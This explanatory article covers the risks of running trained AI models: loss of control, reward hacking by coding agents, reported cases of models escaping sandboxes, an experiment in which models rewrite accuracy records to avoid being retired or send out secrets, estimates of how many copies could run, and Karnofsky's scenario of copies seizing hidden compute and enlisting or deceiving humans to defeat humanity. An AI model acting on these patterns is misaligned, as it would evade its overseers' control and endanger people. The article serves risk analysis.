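# Risks of running trained AI systems: loss of control, direct harm to society, and the effect of many parallel copies

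## How running a trained model differs from training it

The risks of running trained artificial intelligence (AI) systems are the harms that can follow when people use a trained model. A system may escape its operators' control, or it may harm people or institutions while its operators could still switch it off. Either can happen in many places at once, because one trained model can run as many identical copies. These risks differ from those of training, the process that produces the model, although the two overlap more than the usual picture of "first train, then use" suggests.

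### From training to a working agent

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and training consists of adjusting the weights until the output improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network an immense number of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for use. One of its methods, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt tasks, often with tools, and adjusts the weights according to each attempt's score. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

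When training ends, the developer has a set of weights. Anyone else who obtains them and has enough computing power can also run the model. Running a model, also called inference or runtime, means using it after training to produce output or take actions for customers, for the developer's internal use, or in a test. The model processes and produces text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Researchers measure the computing work of training and running a model in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the speed of chips in FLOP per second.

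A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. It has its own task and context (the text it has read and written so far), but the same weights as every other copy. A copy becomes an agent when it uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task over many steps with little human input. Deployment means putting a model to use, either for outside users or only inside the company that made it. Internal deployment often begins well before the public has access.

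Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning on programming problems, rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. In some attempts, the model edits the tests instead of fixing the code, and its score still rises. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, so the trained model tends to tamper with tests when a bug is hard to fix. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification, in which the stated objective (the tests pass) is an imperfect proxy for the intended one (the program works). They illustrate a related fault, goal misgeneralisation, with an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot in a game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In both cases, a developer who looked only at the training scores would have seen no problem.

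### The two phases compared

A model develops dispositions during training and acts on them when it is run. If a coding agent tampers with a test during training, the developer gets a misleading score, and the tampering usually happens in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent from reaching other systems. Once the agent works for a bank, the same habit can lead it to remove the check that keeps a faulty payment program out of service. Every other customer's copy has the habit too. When many copies fail in the same way at the same time because they share the same weights, specialists call it correlated failure.

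A single developer operates a training run, and its staff choose the data, the score and the tools and can halt the run. Authority over a deployed model is spread more widely: the developer sets general limits, a business builds the model into a product, and a user gives it instructions and files. Bengio and colleagues write that how bad an outcome can get depends partly on three features of this environment: the importance of the systems the agent touches, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it has permission to take. Once the bank has installed the coding agent, the developer no longer decides any of these alone. Deployment also increases the number of exposed places, from a few data centres to wherever people use the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users.

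Training a second model of the same kind would cost roughly as much as training the first, whereas running another copy of a trained model costs only the chip time for its session. Pre-training ends after weeks or months, but a trained model can be run indefinitely, which gives rare faults more chances to occur. Suppose the coding agent does serious damage in one session out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 sessions would miss the fault about 99% of the time, and running a million sessions a day would then produce about ten cases daily.

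A developer who finds a training mistake in time can return to an earlier saved version of the weights and train again, though this costs money and takes months. A running model can do harm that nobody can undo, such as an agent sending a customer file to a stranger. Withdrawing a hosted model prevents further harm but doesn't repair the harm already done. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights.

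### Loss of control and direct harm

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this can happen only if a system has the capabilities to undermine control, has a propensity to use them that way, and is deployed where it has or can gain the opportunity. Training supplies most of the capabilities and propensity, while deployment supplies the opportunity, which is one reason a safety argument must cover both phases. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of losing control. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that monitoring will catch such systems or that they will never acquire the necessary capabilities.

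In a rogue deployment, copies of a model run without the permission or knowledge of the people responsible for it. Self-replication means that a system obtains computing power and uses it to start more copies of itself without permission.

Direct harm is damage from a system that its operator or user can still stop. It can come from hostile use, error or sheer volume of use. The damage from the bank's faulty payment program is direct harm because an employee who notices the problem can shut down the coding agent. If the agent had copied its weights to a rented server and kept running there, where neither the bank nor the developer could stop it, that would be loss of control.

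Some real cases are harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused the internal deployment of a model built to work on its own for long periods. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* (2026) reports that the model was instructed to operate only through Slack, a workplace chat service, but found a way to post on public pages of GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed limited use. Because OpenAI could still stop the model, this was not a loss of control under the strict definition of Bengio and colleagues, but under the wider one it was a short and partial loss, since the company had failed to constrain the model. Bengio and colleagues also describe a slower form, passive loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually weakens, even though people could still switch off any single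 system, at least in principle.

### Training that acts on the world

Unlike the training described so far, reinforcement learning includes full inference, because the developer has to run the model to score each attempt. Software gives the current version a task, the model writes code or calls a tool, a computer executes the code or call, and a scoring program grades the result before the weights change.

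*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) formally describes how developers train frontier agents on such sequences of actions. It treats the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. Training searches for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. If the coding agent deletes a shared folder on the way to a solution, the deletion does not affect that total unless someone designed the reward to account for it, and the folder may be permanently lost.

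OpenAI treated this as a practical problem in the second half of 2026. After its agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also paused frontier-model inference on its research computers for any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at or above a set capability level, and estimated that this adds 20% to the computing cost of the monitored inference. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a requirement one would expect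 before a product launch.

An unreleased model can be more dangerous than a released one. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026) notes that researchers often test variants without the public version's guardrails. In an interview with the outlet, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the July incident to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board.

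The distinction between running and training also blurs because developers keep training many models after release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that if they train on records of real sessions, the data may include tricks that hostile users tried, which could teach the agent unsafe behaviour. Further training can also weaken safeguards that earlier training put in place. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that learned to reason its way around its own refusals, and recommends repeating the same safety test at regular points during training. If the coding agent passes a safety test, that result is therefore reliable only until the next update.

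### Jenner's case against the two-phase picture

Erik Jenner (2022), in *breaking down the training deployment dichotomy*, argued that "training" and "deployment" each bundle several properties that need not occur together. A commenter replied that a testing phase was missing. The table sets out both proposals, with Jenner's exceptions in the last column. WebGPT, listed there, was an OpenAI model that learned to answer questions using a web browser.

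| Property | Training | Testing | Deployment | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | change | stay fixed | often stay fixed | developers fine-tune a model already in use |
| Mistakes | expected and cheap | harmless | can be costly | a costly robot breaks while it practises; a misaligned system takes over during training |
| Contact with the world | none, or nobody relies on the output | none | full | WebGPT used the web during training |
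| Situations the model meets | fixed, or changing in known ways | chosen to differ from training | may change unforeseeably | an improving model reaches situations it could not reach before |

Jenner accepted the two-phase view as a good approximation for its time, but he expected that developers would come to use models for important work before finishing them. He also expected them to let models interact with the real world during training, because some skills are hard to learn otherwise, and he thought secure sandboxing of powerful systems was probably infeasible. He suspected that the most important distributional shift happens before release, when a system becomes capable enough to consider plans it had not considered before. Distributional shift is the gap between the situations a model has trained on and those it meets later, and safety arguments often place it at release. The coding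 agent, for example, cannot tamper with tests until it has learned to find the test files, which happens in the middle of training.

He agreed with the commenter that a phase in which failure does no harm would be valuable. But he doubted whether anyone can sandbox a sufficiently powerful system, and whether rules could keep developers from using training methods as useful as WebGPT's. He advised people who argue about "training versus deployment" to name the property they mean.

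The forecast has held up well, with one exception. Companies do use unfinished models internally. OpenAI concluded from the July attack that it cannot rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The exception is open training, which Jenner expected to spread. OpenAI then moved away from it and now keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet. Someone has to enforce that isolation. In September a model in training had reached the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

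### An experiment on risks during training

Jenner argued from a few examples. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to look for harm during training. They study implicit risks, their term for harmful behaviour that neither the training objective nor the reward specifies. The coding agent's test-editing is reward hacking instead, because the model exploits the score itself.

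The researchers started with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model writes Python code to solve a harmless programming problem and is rewarded according to whether the code passes test cases when run. They changed only the system prompt, the standing text that precedes each problem. It might state that a file records the model's accuracy and that the company will retire models that do badly. They then checked whether the submitted code also did something harmful, such as rewriting that file, deleting another model's weights, exhausting the memory or sending secrets to an outside server.

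The team ranks risks by how little prompting the harm needs. At level 1 the prompt asks for the harmful act, at level 2 it hints at a method, and at level 3 it gives only background information. At level 4 the agent must find the text in a file. At level 5 nothing in the current run mentions the harmful act, and the model has only what it absorbed in pre-training. The team wrote 36 prompts for each of the first three levels, 108 in all, and gave each prompt its own training run of at most 20 steps. A run counted as risky if harmful code appeared at least once. The eight models are small, with 4 to 14 billion weights, and two are the same as others on the list but with a reasoning mode switched on.

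| Model | Level 1, explicit instruction | Level 2, hints | Level 3, background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0% | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7% | 49.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2% | 37.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 72.2% | 27.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3% | 33.3% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 68.3% | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 48.3% | 15.8% | 3.3% |
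| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 20.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The 74.4% that Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract, for background information alone, comes from one outlier model. The other seven models scored between 3.3% and 29.2%. A run counts as harmful if even one of its hundreds of programs is harmful, so these percentages are not rates per output. Each of the ten types of harm was also tested with just three or four prompts per level. Still, a result well above zero is informative for models this small. Reasoning models scored lower because they mostly concentrated on the programming problem and disregarded the system prompt.

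At level 4, where the level 3 texts were placed in a file, the scores of the two Qwen3 reasoning models rose from 3.3% and 5.8% to 84.2% and 69.2%. The researchers suggest that agents are easily influenced by what they find in their environment. The file's name, "important_msg.txt", and the instructions to miss nothing important and consider everything found may also have contributed. At level 5, the team mixed invented background documents into a simplified pre-training set of 100 documents. At a share of 10%, these had no effect. From 30% upwards, documents rewritten in the style of company news led the model to write harmful code later, and the score reached 100% in three of four scenarios. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the risk is plausible but may be rare at present.

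The team also followed one level 1 case, a prompt to leak data, over 60 training steps. With the programming reward alone, the share of harmful outputs fell quickly and settled at a low level above zero. The model tended to write harmful code instead of a solution, and lost reward for it. When the team added a reward for following instructions, the share rose. This second reward was highest only for code that carried out the harmful instruction, so the rise is weak evidence about ordinary training. In another test, the team trained three copies of Llama in competition, each with a different recorded accuracy. All three altered the records, and the copy in the lead did so least often.

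Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few cases and no large models, and that such behaviour probably occurs only sporadically under current practice. They do not expect sandboxes to remove it. Some sandboxes allow network access by default, and several open-source training programs don't use a sandbox.

Another reason to use the phrase "training-time risk" with care is that the harmful code typically appeared within the first 20 steps, when training had had little time to change the weights. At levels 1 to 4, then, the models mostly already had the disposition to write such code, and the training loop gave them a computer on which to act. The experiment is good evidence that running a model is risky even during training, but weaker evidence that training itself produces the harm.

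### Which differences survive

Mistakes during training can have serious consequences, at least for agents with tools, and a model's weights can change while it is in use. Forming a disposition is still different from acting on it, but the two don't happen in separate periods, because reinforcement learning alternates between them thousands of times. A developer can undo a change in disposition by restoring old weights, but cannot take back an action, whether the model is in training or in use.

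The differences in cost, reach, duration and authority are more robust. They grow gradually as a model moves from research to internal and then external deployment, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses three stages instead of two. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) and monitors it closely, because employees can now give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal systems. For external deployment, the company adds protection against misuse and against misalignment at scale.

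Reinforcement learning also involves running many copies of a model, but one company pays for them, knows where they are and can stop them. OpenAI says it can now halt model output in its research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop, IT之家 reported. A developer can also cut off a hosted coding agent, though this interrupts every customer, and it has no equivalent way to stop copies that run on other people's computers.

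## How many copies can run: estimates from 2022 to 2026

The number of copies that the holder of a model's weights can run depends on how much computing power they have and how much each copy uses. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made an early estimate in 2022. He imagined a system, arriving around 2036, that could do any job a person can do remotely. Training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and running each copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years of work.

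That is roughly 300 million copies running for one year. Karnofsky wrote that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He concluded that this many copies could defeat humanity if they coordinated, even if none was smarter than a human.

Both inputs came from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky assumed a tenth of her central estimate for the computing power needed to run each copy. Changing only that input to her central estimate would cut the population to about 30 million. But he noted that using her central estimates throughout would strengthen his point, although the system would arrive later.

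A reader asked what would happen if the developer had spent nearly all its money on training. Karnofsky replied that a company that could raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again after the project succeeded, and that computing would keep getting cheaper.

His 300 million is an amount of work, expressed as copies running for a year, not the number of copies the training chips could run at once. If those chips had finished training in 100 days, they could run more than a billion copies for the next 100 days. Calculating how many copies could run at once therefore also requires knowing how long training took.

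### The rule behind the estimates

For a language model, the number of copies that can run follows from two standard approximations. To process one token, the model multiplies each of its N weights by an input and adds the result to a total, so running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training also requires computing how to adjust every weight, which takes about another 4N FLOP per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

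If the developer spends the same computing power on running the model, it gets 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens. The size of the model cancels out, because a bigger model costs more per token both to train and to run. If training took t seconds, the same chips can process 3D/t tokens per second. If each copy needs r tokens per second, then:

copies = 3D / (r × t)

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run. OpenAI released the model in 2023. He estimated that training used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or about 10 million seconds. OpenAI had not published N or D, so he relied on Chinchilla scaling, the finding that a fixed training budget gives the best results with about 20 tokens per weight. Setting D = 20N gives roughly 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens. By the rule above, the same chips could produce 30 trillion tokens in another 115 days, or 3 million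 per second. Davidson allowed each copy 10 tokens per second, a deliberately generous figure for everything a person writes, says and thinks, which gives 300,000 copies.

A later retelling of this calculation gives the training compute as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Over 115 days, that is 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, not the 3 × 10¹⁸ it gives. Only Davidson's original figure for training compute leads to 300,000.

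Davidson then supposed that GPT-5 would have ten times the weights and ten times the training data, and GPT-6 ten times as many again. Since D grows tenfold at each step, the rule gives 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, an audio post from their blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and Piper said that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce by 100,000. For a laboratory with 300 researchers, that means 30 million copies, which matches Davidson's figure for GPT-6 and is a hundred times his figure for GPT-4.

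### Forecasts for more capable models

Later forecasters considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that he expected companies to run many millions of AGIs. He suggested perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people, soon working at more than ten times human speed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of copies. He expected each copy to work 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and thought clusters would be large enough for this by about 2027.

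Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how many copies could run. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It covers only the copies that the leading company would assign to its own research, which Dean expected to use 6% of the company's computing power.

| Forecast | Computing power assumed | Number | Speed of each |
|---|---|---|---|
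| Karnofsky, 2022 | the training budget of a human-level system, spent again over a year | about 300 million copies | human |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | the chips that trained it | 300,000 copies | 10 tokens per second |
| Davidson, GPT-6 as he imagined it | the chips that trained it | 30 million copies | 10 tokens per second |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | a company's chips for running models when AGI arrives | perhaps 100 million human-equivalents | soon over 10 times human |
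| Amodei, 2024 | the training resources of about 2027 | millions of copies | 10 to 100 times human |
| Dean, early 2027 | 6% of the leading company's computing power | 300,000 copies | 230 tokens per second |
| Dean, late 2027 | the same share of a larger total | 600,000 copies | 430 tokens per second |

The forecasts differ less than they appear to, because some count copies and others count the people whose work the copies could do. Amodei's millions of copies would amount to tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents. Dean's 300,000 fast copies would do the work of about 7 million copies running at Davidson's 10 tokens per second, and his 600,000 would do the work of about 26 million. Dean's summary forecasts about a million copies at 500 words per second at the end of 2027, which implies about two and a half times as many tokens as his table.

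The largest source of disagreement is how the compute needed to run a model changes as training compute grows. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days, about the largest training run that some forecasters consider feasible by 2030, and again allows 10 tokens per second per copy. If the compute per token rises in proportion to training compute, the developer can run about 350,000 copies, hardly more than Davidson calculated for GPT-4. Under Chinchilla scaling, model size grows with the square root of training compute, and the count is about 28 million. If each token takes no more compute than it did with GPT-4, the count is 2.3 billion.

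An estimate based on the human brain falls near the middle of the range. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. At that rate, the same chips could run 23 million copies. The agreement with Chinchilla scaling is probably a coincidence, because the brain estimate doesn't depend on how developers train language models.

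Aschenbrenner assumed a roughly constant cost per token. His evidence was that GPT-4 cost less per token in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release, although GPT-4 was far more capable. He also assumed that a person's inner speech runs at 100 tokens per minute, a sixth of Davidson's figure, which alone multiplies the number of human-equivalents by six.

Even with the same model and chips, an operator can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Copies can share chips. A server loads the weights once and advances hundreds of sessions together, keeping a separate record in memory of what each session has read and written. Adding sessions spreads the work of fetching the weights over more tokens, but eventually their records fill the memory.

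Dean calculated both extremes for 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expected in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion weights. If the company loaded the full model on every chip and ran 440 sessions on each, it could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If it instead spread each loaded model over ten chips and ran ten sessions on it, it would have 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall to about a fifteenth. A company would accept that loss for work that cannot be divided among copies, such as a long proof in which every step depends on the previous one.

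### What OpenAI could run in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated that OpenAI could assign 7 million "digital workers" to the tasks that its GPT-5 model could already do. The 90% interval was 400,000 to about 300 million.

The calculation starts with chips. Epoch measures them in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million of these and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Chips that run models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so Epoch assumed that they reach only 5% to 30% of their top speed. That leaves about 10²⁵ FLOP per day. (Dean assumes 30% to 40% for training. The 3D rule ignores this difference, so counts based on it may be several times too high.)

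GPT-5, like many recent models, uses only some of its weights for each token. Epoch estimated that 50 to 300 billion are active, which means 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token and 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day. It checked this against usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for companies that connect to the model directly, that makes 20 trillion tokens per day. Epoch combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

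Converting tokens into workers is harder, and Epoch did it in two ways. People think at about 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If one GPT-5 token is worth one human token, OpenAI could run about 80 million workers. The second method uses software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods to get its median estimate of 7 million.

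The second conversion deserves more weight for agents, because it is based on tasks the model completed. But it covers only software, and Epoch points out that GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person to translate a text. The number of workers therefore depends on the job, even with the same chips and model.

Epoch also compared its result with the brain method. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP per day by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch called this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger than 100,000.

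The figure of 7 million workers describes what the chips serving OpenAI's customers could do if OpenAI gave them full-time work instead. The number of copies actually running, counted as sessions, was lower. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million per second. If each session produces 100 tokens per second, a speed that Dean uses for models of that period, about 2.2 million copies were running at an average moment, most of them answering users' questions.

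OpenAI's fleet has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates it at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch derived this estimate from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres used about 1.9 gigawatts of power. An installed H100 uses about 1,450 watts. A GB200, a newer chip, uses about 2,090 watts but does the work of two and a half H100s. A fleet of only H100s would therefore have come to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and a fleet of only GB200s to 2.3 million. Epoch used Nvidia's sales to estimate the mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million, so the estimate seems fairly reliable.

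Part of the rise from 1.1 to 1.74 million is growth, since OpenAI was quadrupling its computing power every year and the two estimates are about three months apart. During 2025 the company used about half of its computing power to run models. If that share also held at the end of the year, it had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for running them, 1.8 times the earlier number. The estimate based on chips then rises to between 18 and 180 trillion tokens per day, while the one based on messages does not change. The median of 7 million workers would rise to about 13 million if customers or agents kept all the new chips busy, but if demand had not grown, the extra capacity would have gone unused.

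Both figures leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch thinks these chips could equal up to 25% of OpenAI's fleet. Because all of them run models, they could increase the capacity for running models by up to 50%.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that OpenAI's computing power would grow about fourfold again in 2026, to some 7 million H100-equivalents by December. Dean had forecast that level for the leading company in early 2027. If half of that capacity ran a model that needed as little computing power as GPT-5, and tasks needed no more tokens than before, the count would be about 50 million workers. OpenAI's newer models may well need more computing power to run.

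Copies of an open-weight model, or of one whose weights someone has stolen, can run on more than a single company's fleet. Epoch AI estimated the world's operating stock at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI used 10% to 15%. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. At the ratio in the October estimate, the whole stock could run about 230 million workers. Nobody could gather all of it, but much of it lies outside the companies that train the most capable models.

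### More computing per task means fewer copies

Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have about 5 trillion weights, whereas Epoch estimates that it has 50 to 300 billion active weights. This is partly why OpenAI was producing about 220 million tokens per second in 2025, rather than the 30 million that Davidson's 3 million copies would have needed. Aschenbrenner's assumption about the cost of a token has been more accurate so far.

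The forecasts underestimated how many tokens a task would need. Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens per minute comes to 6,000 tokens per hour of human work, and Davidson's rate of 10 per second comes to 36,000. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, which is 17 to 167 times Aschenbrenner's figure and 3 to 28 times Davidson's. If the first AGI needs as many, Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 million human-equivalents falls to between 600,000 and 6 million.

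The reason is inference scaling, which means using more computing on each task to get a better result. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps. An agent tries an approach, reads the error message and starts again, and some systems produce many answers and select the best. If each task needs 100 times more computing, the same chips can either handle a hundredth as many tasks at once or run as many copies as before, with each taking 100 times longer to finish.

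A user can choose how much inference to pay for, so the effect varies by task. OpenAI showed its o3 model using about 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. A company might use that much on a hard mathematical problem and almost nothing extra on sorting e-mail. The first system to reach human level at difficult work could therefore be expensive and run in few copies on that work, but run in millions of copies on easier jobs. Using more computing for inference also makes a model's training budget less reliable for predicting its abilities, which is a problem for laws that use that budget as a threshold.

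Developers can also use more computing in training so that each later copy needs less to run. They can train a small model for longer than the Chinchilla recipe suggests, or use the output of a large model to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The number of copies can then recover after a new ability first appears in a model that takes a lot of computing to run. Dean's scenario depends on this, with the company's best model shrinking from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027.

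The distinction between tokens and tasks also applies to prices. When Epoch AI made its estimate, GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens. An hour-long software task therefore cost between $1 and $10, while a software engineer would earn $50 to $100 for it. A tenfold fall in the price per token doesn't make a task cheaper if the task uses ten times as many tokens. With 100 times more inference, the same task would cost $100 to $1,000. Few companies would run millions of copies at that price, even if the chips were available.

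The price of a token covers more than the cost of the chips. In Epoch AI's October estimate, each H100-equivalent produced about 1.6 million tokens per hour. Epoch AI also reports that the price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. At $2 an hour, the chips cost about $1.20 per million tokens, though this figure is very rough because the token estimate has a wide range. A company that runs its own model pays closer to this than to the list price, so it can afford more copies than any customer.

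The price of renting AI chips stopped falling in 2026. In May, Epoch AI reported that hourly rents had risen about 30% that year and that purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one data centre, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of another. While rents are rising, tokens can get cheaper only through more efficient models and newer chips. The rise also suggests that the large cloud companies, at least, had little idle capacity on which extra copies could have run unnoticed.

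Estimates of how many copies could run are far above the numbers of agents that companies have reported. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Epoch estimated that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If only a third of that compute ran models, and those models took as little compute to run as GPT-5, the company had the capacity to do the work of nearly 6 million people. By the METR-based measure, an agent that produced 100 tokens per second without a pause would do the work of one to ten people, so the 30,000 agents would account for 0.5% to 5% of that capacity.

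Real agents often pause to wait for a program to finish or a person to reply. Anthropic's customers also use much of its capacity, and the figure covers only one platform. Still, 30,000 agents is several times the staff of most AI companies, and moving chips from customers to agents would take far less time than building new chips.

### Why twice the chips can give more than twice the output

The owner of extra chips can use some of them to train a better model, so the number of copies does not measure everything the chips make possible. Epoch AI calls this "train once, deploy many" and expresses it in a simple formula. A company that uses an amount of computing power T to train its models and I to run them obtains an output f(T, I), such as working code or designs for better chips.

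Epoch assumes that running twice as many copies of the same model doubles the output, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of running compute for a model trained with compute T. It also assumes that a company can trade training compute against running compute. If the company divides T by x and multiplies I by xᶜ, the output stays the same. The exponent c is the number of tenfold increases in running compute needed to make up for one tenfold cut in training compute.

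The formula follows in one step. Choosing x = T reduces training to 1, so f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ), and by the first assumption this equals g(1) × I × Tᶜ. Output is therefore proportional to:

I × Tᶜ

Epoch's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. A company that doubles its chips can double both T and I, which multiplies its output by 2¹⁺ᶜ. If c is 1, output quadruples. It doubles because there are twice as many copies, and doubles again because each copy gets more out of the computing it uses. A human workforce does not grow this way, because an employer cannot copy a well-trained person.

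If AI systems also made the chips, more chips would lead to better models and more copies, which would then produce chips at a faster rate. In Epoch's toy model of such an economy, growth is faster than exponential, though the model assumes that chips never wear out and that the economy reinvests everything it makes.

A company can trade training compute for running compute only over a limited range, often a few powers of ten. Beyond that, no amount of extra running compute can replace the missing training. Epoch shows that the result still holds if the company increases both together and keeps the ratio of T to I within bounds. But the gains must end at some point, because the cost of producing a token cannot keep falling towards zero and because, for any given task, training beyond a certain level makes no useful difference. The formula also assumes constant prices, although a large increase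 in AI output would lower the price of whatever the systems produce.

Its weakest part may be the assumption that twice as many copies do twice the work. In Dean's scenario, the leading company has enough chips to run many more AI researchers, but it uses only 6% of its computing power for them. By the end of 2027 it reserves 35% for experiments, because additional researchers would otherwise have no computing power to test their ideas.

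How much harm extra copies can do depends on whether the work can be split into independent parts. A fraudster who messages separate victims can reach almost twice as many people with twice as many copies. Someone searching for a single flaw in one system gains less, because copies with the same weights are likely to try many of the same things unless they share their findings and divide up the remaining work.

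## Loss of control by running systems: scenarios and tests up to early 2026

Karnofsky calculated his figure of 300 million copies as part of his argument that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence, a system far beyond any human mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, described one that could break into software worldwide, manipulate people at will and develop new weapons. Karnofsky did not dispute such arguments, but he thought the danger did not depend on them.

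Karnofsky left aside why AI systems would attack anyone. He asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building systems that join forces against humanity, and to consider whether the systems would win. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that an attack could succeed, not how likely one is. Karnofsky thought the possibility alone was reason to worry, since people seldom build anything that could end civilisation.

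### Karnofsky's premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Each system can do any work that a person could do from a remote computer, including science, programming and financial trading.
2. The systems become so numerous that they rival the human population.
3. They coordinate with one another against people.
4. They secure computing power that people cannot shut down.
5. From there they gather enough weapons, equipment or control over other people's computers to win.

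For the second premise, the 300 million copies are only a starting point. Copies that do skilled work can earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on the chips they have. Karnofsky thought this could quickly raise the population to billions. He compared the copies to a huge and growing group of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

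The fourth premise is needed because most copies run in a limited number of data centres, which people could shut down or attack once they recognised the threat. Karnofsky therefore supposed that the systems would first need a base. Human allies, won over by promises, deception or threats, might rent the property and servers, so that the base would formally belong to people. Or the copies might stay on a company's servers while appearing to do their assigned work. He expected that such a base could later deter an attack, as some small countries do today.

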